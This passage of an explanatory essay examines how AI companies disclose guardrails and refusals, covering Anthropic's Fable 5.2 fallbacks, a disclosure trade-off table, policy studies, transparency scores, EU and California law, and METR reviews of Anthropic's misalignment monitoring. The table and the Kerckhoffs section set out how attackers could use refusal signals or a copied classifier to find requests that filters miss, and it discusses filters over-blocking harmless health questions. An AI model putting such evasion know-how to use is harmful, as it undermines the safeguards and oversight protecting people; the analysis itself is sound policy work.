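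This fits the argument that visible mistakes get corrected but doesn't prove it. Anthropic asked users to keep sending feedback, but it attributes the improvement to experts' comments and retraining. It gives no figure for how much users' reports helped. It had also planned from the start to narrow the safeguards.

### The safeguards in Fable 5.2

The latest release still has visible fallbacks. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Life scientists can apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme like the one for security work.

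The page doesn't mention a safeguard for frontier model development. That is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped it, since the launch post for Fable 5 didn't mention the original safeguard either. The page even advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, saying it can run experiments and improve a model's scores with little supervision.

However, Anthropic did limit some of the model's research skills during training. Such a limit can't trigger a notice, because the model does badly without any classifier intervening. Users who get a weak answer about training a language model again can't tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary failure. Evaluators are still better off than they were in June, because a limit in the weights applies to every request, so a test of Fable 5.2 at least measures the same weakened skill that its users get.

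## What companies could disclose and what it would change

Companies can report a filter's decision in an on-screen notice, but they can tell users about a limit that comes from a model's training only in a document. They could separately disclose that a guardrail acted, which layer acted, which rule applied, how the whole system is arranged, and how often it makes mistakes. Each disclosure could correct a different false belief, but it could also reveal something useful to an attacker. The messages to the nursing student in the table are invented.

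| Disclosure | What the student might read | False belief it could correct | What it could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail acted | "A safety measure shortened this answer." | No reliable figure exists | A pass-or-fail signal after every attempt |
| The layer | "A separate filter blocked this before the model saw it." | The chatbot disapproved of the question | The component to attack |
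| The rule | "We limit details about overdoses." | A banned word or the account's history was responsible | The part of the request to disguise |
| The arrangement | A public description of the filters and the order in which they run | The chatbot knows why a filter blocked something | Kinds of input that no filter reads |
| The error rate | "We wrongly block about one in 250 harmless health questions." | A refusal means the user did something wrong | The subjects on which the filter misses most, if the figures are detailed |

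A notice that a guardrail acted is most useful if the company always shows one, because a missing notice is then evidence that no guardrail acted. Someone who gets two different answers without a notice then has good reason to attribute the difference to chance. A single hidden safeguard, like the one in the first version of Fable 5, removes that benefit for the whole product.

A company can easily identify which layer handled a request when a classifier or router acts, because the software records it. This is harder when the model declines, since refusal training and the system prompt both influence the response. The company would have to rerun the request several times without the relevant instruction and compare the results. To keep its notice truthful, the company might have to say only that the model declined.

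No disclosure in the table shows why a company set a rule. Anthropic's published rule on song lyrics, for example, didn't show whether a lawsuit had prompted it. The company can state its reasons, but users have to decide whether to believe them.

Error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a million people each ask one health question, and 1,000 of them intend harm. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest will stop 950 harmful requests and 3,996 harmless ones. The company could truthfully say either that it blocks only one harmless question in 250 or that 81% of the people it blocks are innocent. The second figure would reassure the student more, but a company has less reason to publish it.

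### What the policies said in 2024

In late 2024, companies were much better at listing forbidden content than at describing how they detected it. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 American tools for generating text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected 12 tools' policies in September and those of Meta AI and xAI in December. The rules on moderation were spread across 44 pages of terms, guidelines and help articles, and only one tool, CivitAI, had a separate content policy.

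The policies for all 14 tools prohibited users from getting around restrictions. Only half mentioned automated detectors or filters, five mentioned human review, and five described training models to be safer. They gave few details; Adobe's guidelines for its image generator Firefly, for example, said that the company might "use available technologies, vendors, or processes" to flag output. Users who believed Firefly had a list of banned words could not have confirmed or ruled that out from the guidelines.

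The policies also gave little help after a refusal. The policies for five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered restricted accounts rather than blocked requests. Only three invited feedback from users who thought the tool had wrongly blocked or removed something. DreamStudio's help page told people whose images were blurred that they could "always try again with a different prompt". That advice encourages the trial and error that led users to their theories about forbidden words.

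Gao and colleagues also found no clear explanation of why the companies moderate content, beyond general statements about safety and responsible development, so users had to guess the motive. The researchers searched for policies by hand and may have missed some pages. They also studied what companies wrote, and the level of detail in a policy may not reflect how well the system works.

A summary of the study by the University of Chicago recommends that companies publish their banned terms and explain how they make moderation decisions. Publishing a filter's word list would settle most arguments about it, but would also show evaders which words to avoid. A company whose filter judges meaning could correct the belief that it bans particular words by saying that it has no list, which would be much less risky.

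### What companies publish now

The large companies have since published much more about their rules. Anthropic publishes its core system prompts and a constitution, which sets out the values and priorities it trains Claude to follow. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and which instructions should take priority. xAI put Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025. Google publishes guidelines on what the Gemini app should avoid and describes the filters developers can adjust.

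These documents describe intended behaviour. If ChatGPT refuses a question that the Model Spec would allow, the document helps a user argue that the refusal was a mistake, but it doesn't show which layer caused the refusal. A published prompt is more useful for that because outsiders can test its wording. It can still mislead people about a fault that comes from training, as GPT-4o's prompt did during the flattery episode.

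Companies differ in how much they disclose about individual refusals. Anthropic's notices and developer codes often identify a classifier, while OpenAI has declined to describe some of its checks.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of companies. It scores 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three groups of indicators bear most directly on guardrails. The first covers the rules for a model's behaviour, including its system prompt. The second covers the company's rules for users and how it enforces them. The third covers the safeguards the company added after a model's initial training and how it protects the model from theft.

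| Company | Overall score out of 100 | Rules for the model | Rules for users | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 75% | 80% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| xAI | 14 | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 67% | 69% | 37% |

Companies document their rules much better than their safeguards. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, and no company released enough for outsiders to repeat them. A company can get a perfect score for its rules without publishing all of its system prompts, because it gets the point for system prompts if it discloses the default prompt in one product. Anthropic scored 100% although it leaves some versions of its prompts unpublished.

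The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers had to gather the information for Anthropic and xAI themselves. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, so they don't reflect anything the companies have published since the researchers finished scoring.

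### What the law requires companies to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but most of the other information it demands goes to regulators or to businesses that build on the models. Developers can comply by following a code of practice. According to Wan and colleagues, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, while xAI signed part and Meta declined. Penalties under these rules became possible on 2 August 2026.

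The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and very serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce those dangers. The summaries include a high-level description of the safeguards. Companies may remove details if publishing them would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

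California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in a similar way. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives the model's intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

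Neither law requires a chatbot to tell the nursing student that a filter blocked a question about paracetamol. Much of what companies must report is also not made public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour non-public disclosure. Such a disclosure may show a regulator how a safeguard works, but users will still have to guess.

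A closer model for explaining refusals is Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers services that store information for their users, such as social networks. When such a service removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks its rules, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

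- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content breaches it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The student would learn from a statement like this that a guardrail acted, which rule applied and whether the decision was automated, but not whether a classifier or the model's training was responsible. Article 15 of the same law also requires regular public reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation.

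Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot refusal, because it is about restrictions on information that a user provided and the service stores, and a refusal only withholds new text. It is more likely to apply if a company removes a custom chatbot that someone has published in its store, or a conversation they have shared by a public link. A lawyer could argue either way about suspending an account over its stored conversations. Regulators could treat a chatbot's web search as a search engine, which has duties of its own under the Act, but this wouldn't by itself bring refusals under Article 17.

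### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Companies have a serious security reason to withhold some of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are separate reasons. The wording of a refusal notice has little commercial value, but the examples used to train a classifier could be useful to both attackers and rivals.

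The usual reply comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Designers still follow this principle, partly because designs leak and partly because public scrutiny finds mistakes. For chatbots, the principle implies that a guardrail is bad if it works only while nobody understands it.

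The comparison with ciphers fails because a classifier has nothing like a key. Someone who knows exactly how a good cipher works still has to search an impossibly large number of keys, whereas someone with a copy of an imperfect classifier can search directly for requests it misses. The company can't fix this as quickly as it could replace a stolen key, because it has to retrain the classifier, and the new version may well make many of the same mistakes.

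Suppose a classifier misses 1% of an attacker's disguised requests and each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five attempts and 63% for 100. If a company suspends accounts after five blocked requests, even an imperfect filter gives it considerable protection, at least until the attacker opens more accounts. The limit on attempts no longer helps if the attacker can run a copy of the classifier on their own computer.

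This is a good argument for keeping a classifier's weights and detailed test failures secret, but a much weaker one for hiding that the classifier exists or what kind of harm it looks for. Anthropic already gives developers some of this information in its refusal categories, so an attacker can get it by opening a developer account. Withholding the category from app users mainly keeps it from innocent people, unless the app's safeguards differ from the API's.

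Anthropic has published the general design of one classifier system, but not the system itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company generated training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the company's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels within about a week. Knowing the design didn't make the system easy to beat, but the demonstration doesn't show how those four would have done without the paper.

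Describing the arrangement can be riskier if it reveals a gap. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested text-only classifiers that didn't read part of the input. Announcing such a gap before fixing it would help attackers far more than users. The company could fix it first and describe it later, as software firms often do with security flaws.

Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction about theft of a model's weights, arguing that companies can describe their protections in enough detail to satisfy the index with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google disclose enough to earn this point, although both cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators. That suggests the level of detail in a disclosure matters more than its subject.

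### Explanations for removed Reddit posts

The best large study of how explanations affect people's later behaviour is *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), which analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Volunteer moderators and automated tools had removed some of these posts, sometimes telling the user why. The paper used regression models to relate these explanations to what users posted afterwards and whether moderators removed their later posts.

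Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. That is encouraging for chatbot companies, which could not have a person explain every refusal.

The study was observational, however, since nobody assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain themselves more often to people who seem willing to learn, and communities that explain removals may differ in other ways. The researchers controlled for some differences but couldn't account for all of them.

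The analogy with chatbots is also flawed because the nursing student has broken no sensible rule. A Reddit user whose post broke a rule can learn the rule and follow it next time, but an explanation can teach the student only how to satisfy the filter. If refusals fell after people received explanations, the only clear success would be if they had started to phrase their questions more clearly. They might instead have learned to evade the guardrail or stopped asking.

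Reddit's moderators also usually know why they removed a post, whereas a chatbot's explanation of a classifier's decision may be a guess. Jhaver and colleagues measured people's behavior but not their beliefs, so their study can't show whether explanations correct folk theories.

### When public evidence misleads

Readers can still misjudge a safeguard's strength after a company publishes a long description of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. The appendix covers automated checks after the fact, classifiers that can block an action, and the limitations of these measures. Anthropic redacted some material from the public version.

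METR's reviewers saw the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

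An outsider could therefore have read the public report carefully and still overestimated the monitoring. This monitoring is different from the filters that refuse a chatbot user's question, but the same thing could happen with those. A company might accurately describe a classifier and its average accuracy but leave out the failures that would most change a reader's mind.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says the conclusions didn't change during the company's checks.

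A company may also be mistaken about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of risks from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Any description of the classifier that the company published during those months could have been wrong without the company realizing it.

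Independent evaluators can check secret evidence without publishing it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, which the August reviewers did not have. In its next assessment, in November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing.

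The public would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, and that companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. The problem is probably easier to solve for everyday guardrails than for the loss-of-control risks Cotra discusses. An evaluator could send a classifier a secret set of harmless health questions every month and publish the share it blocked. That number would show the nursing student how common such mistakes are while revealing very little to attackers.
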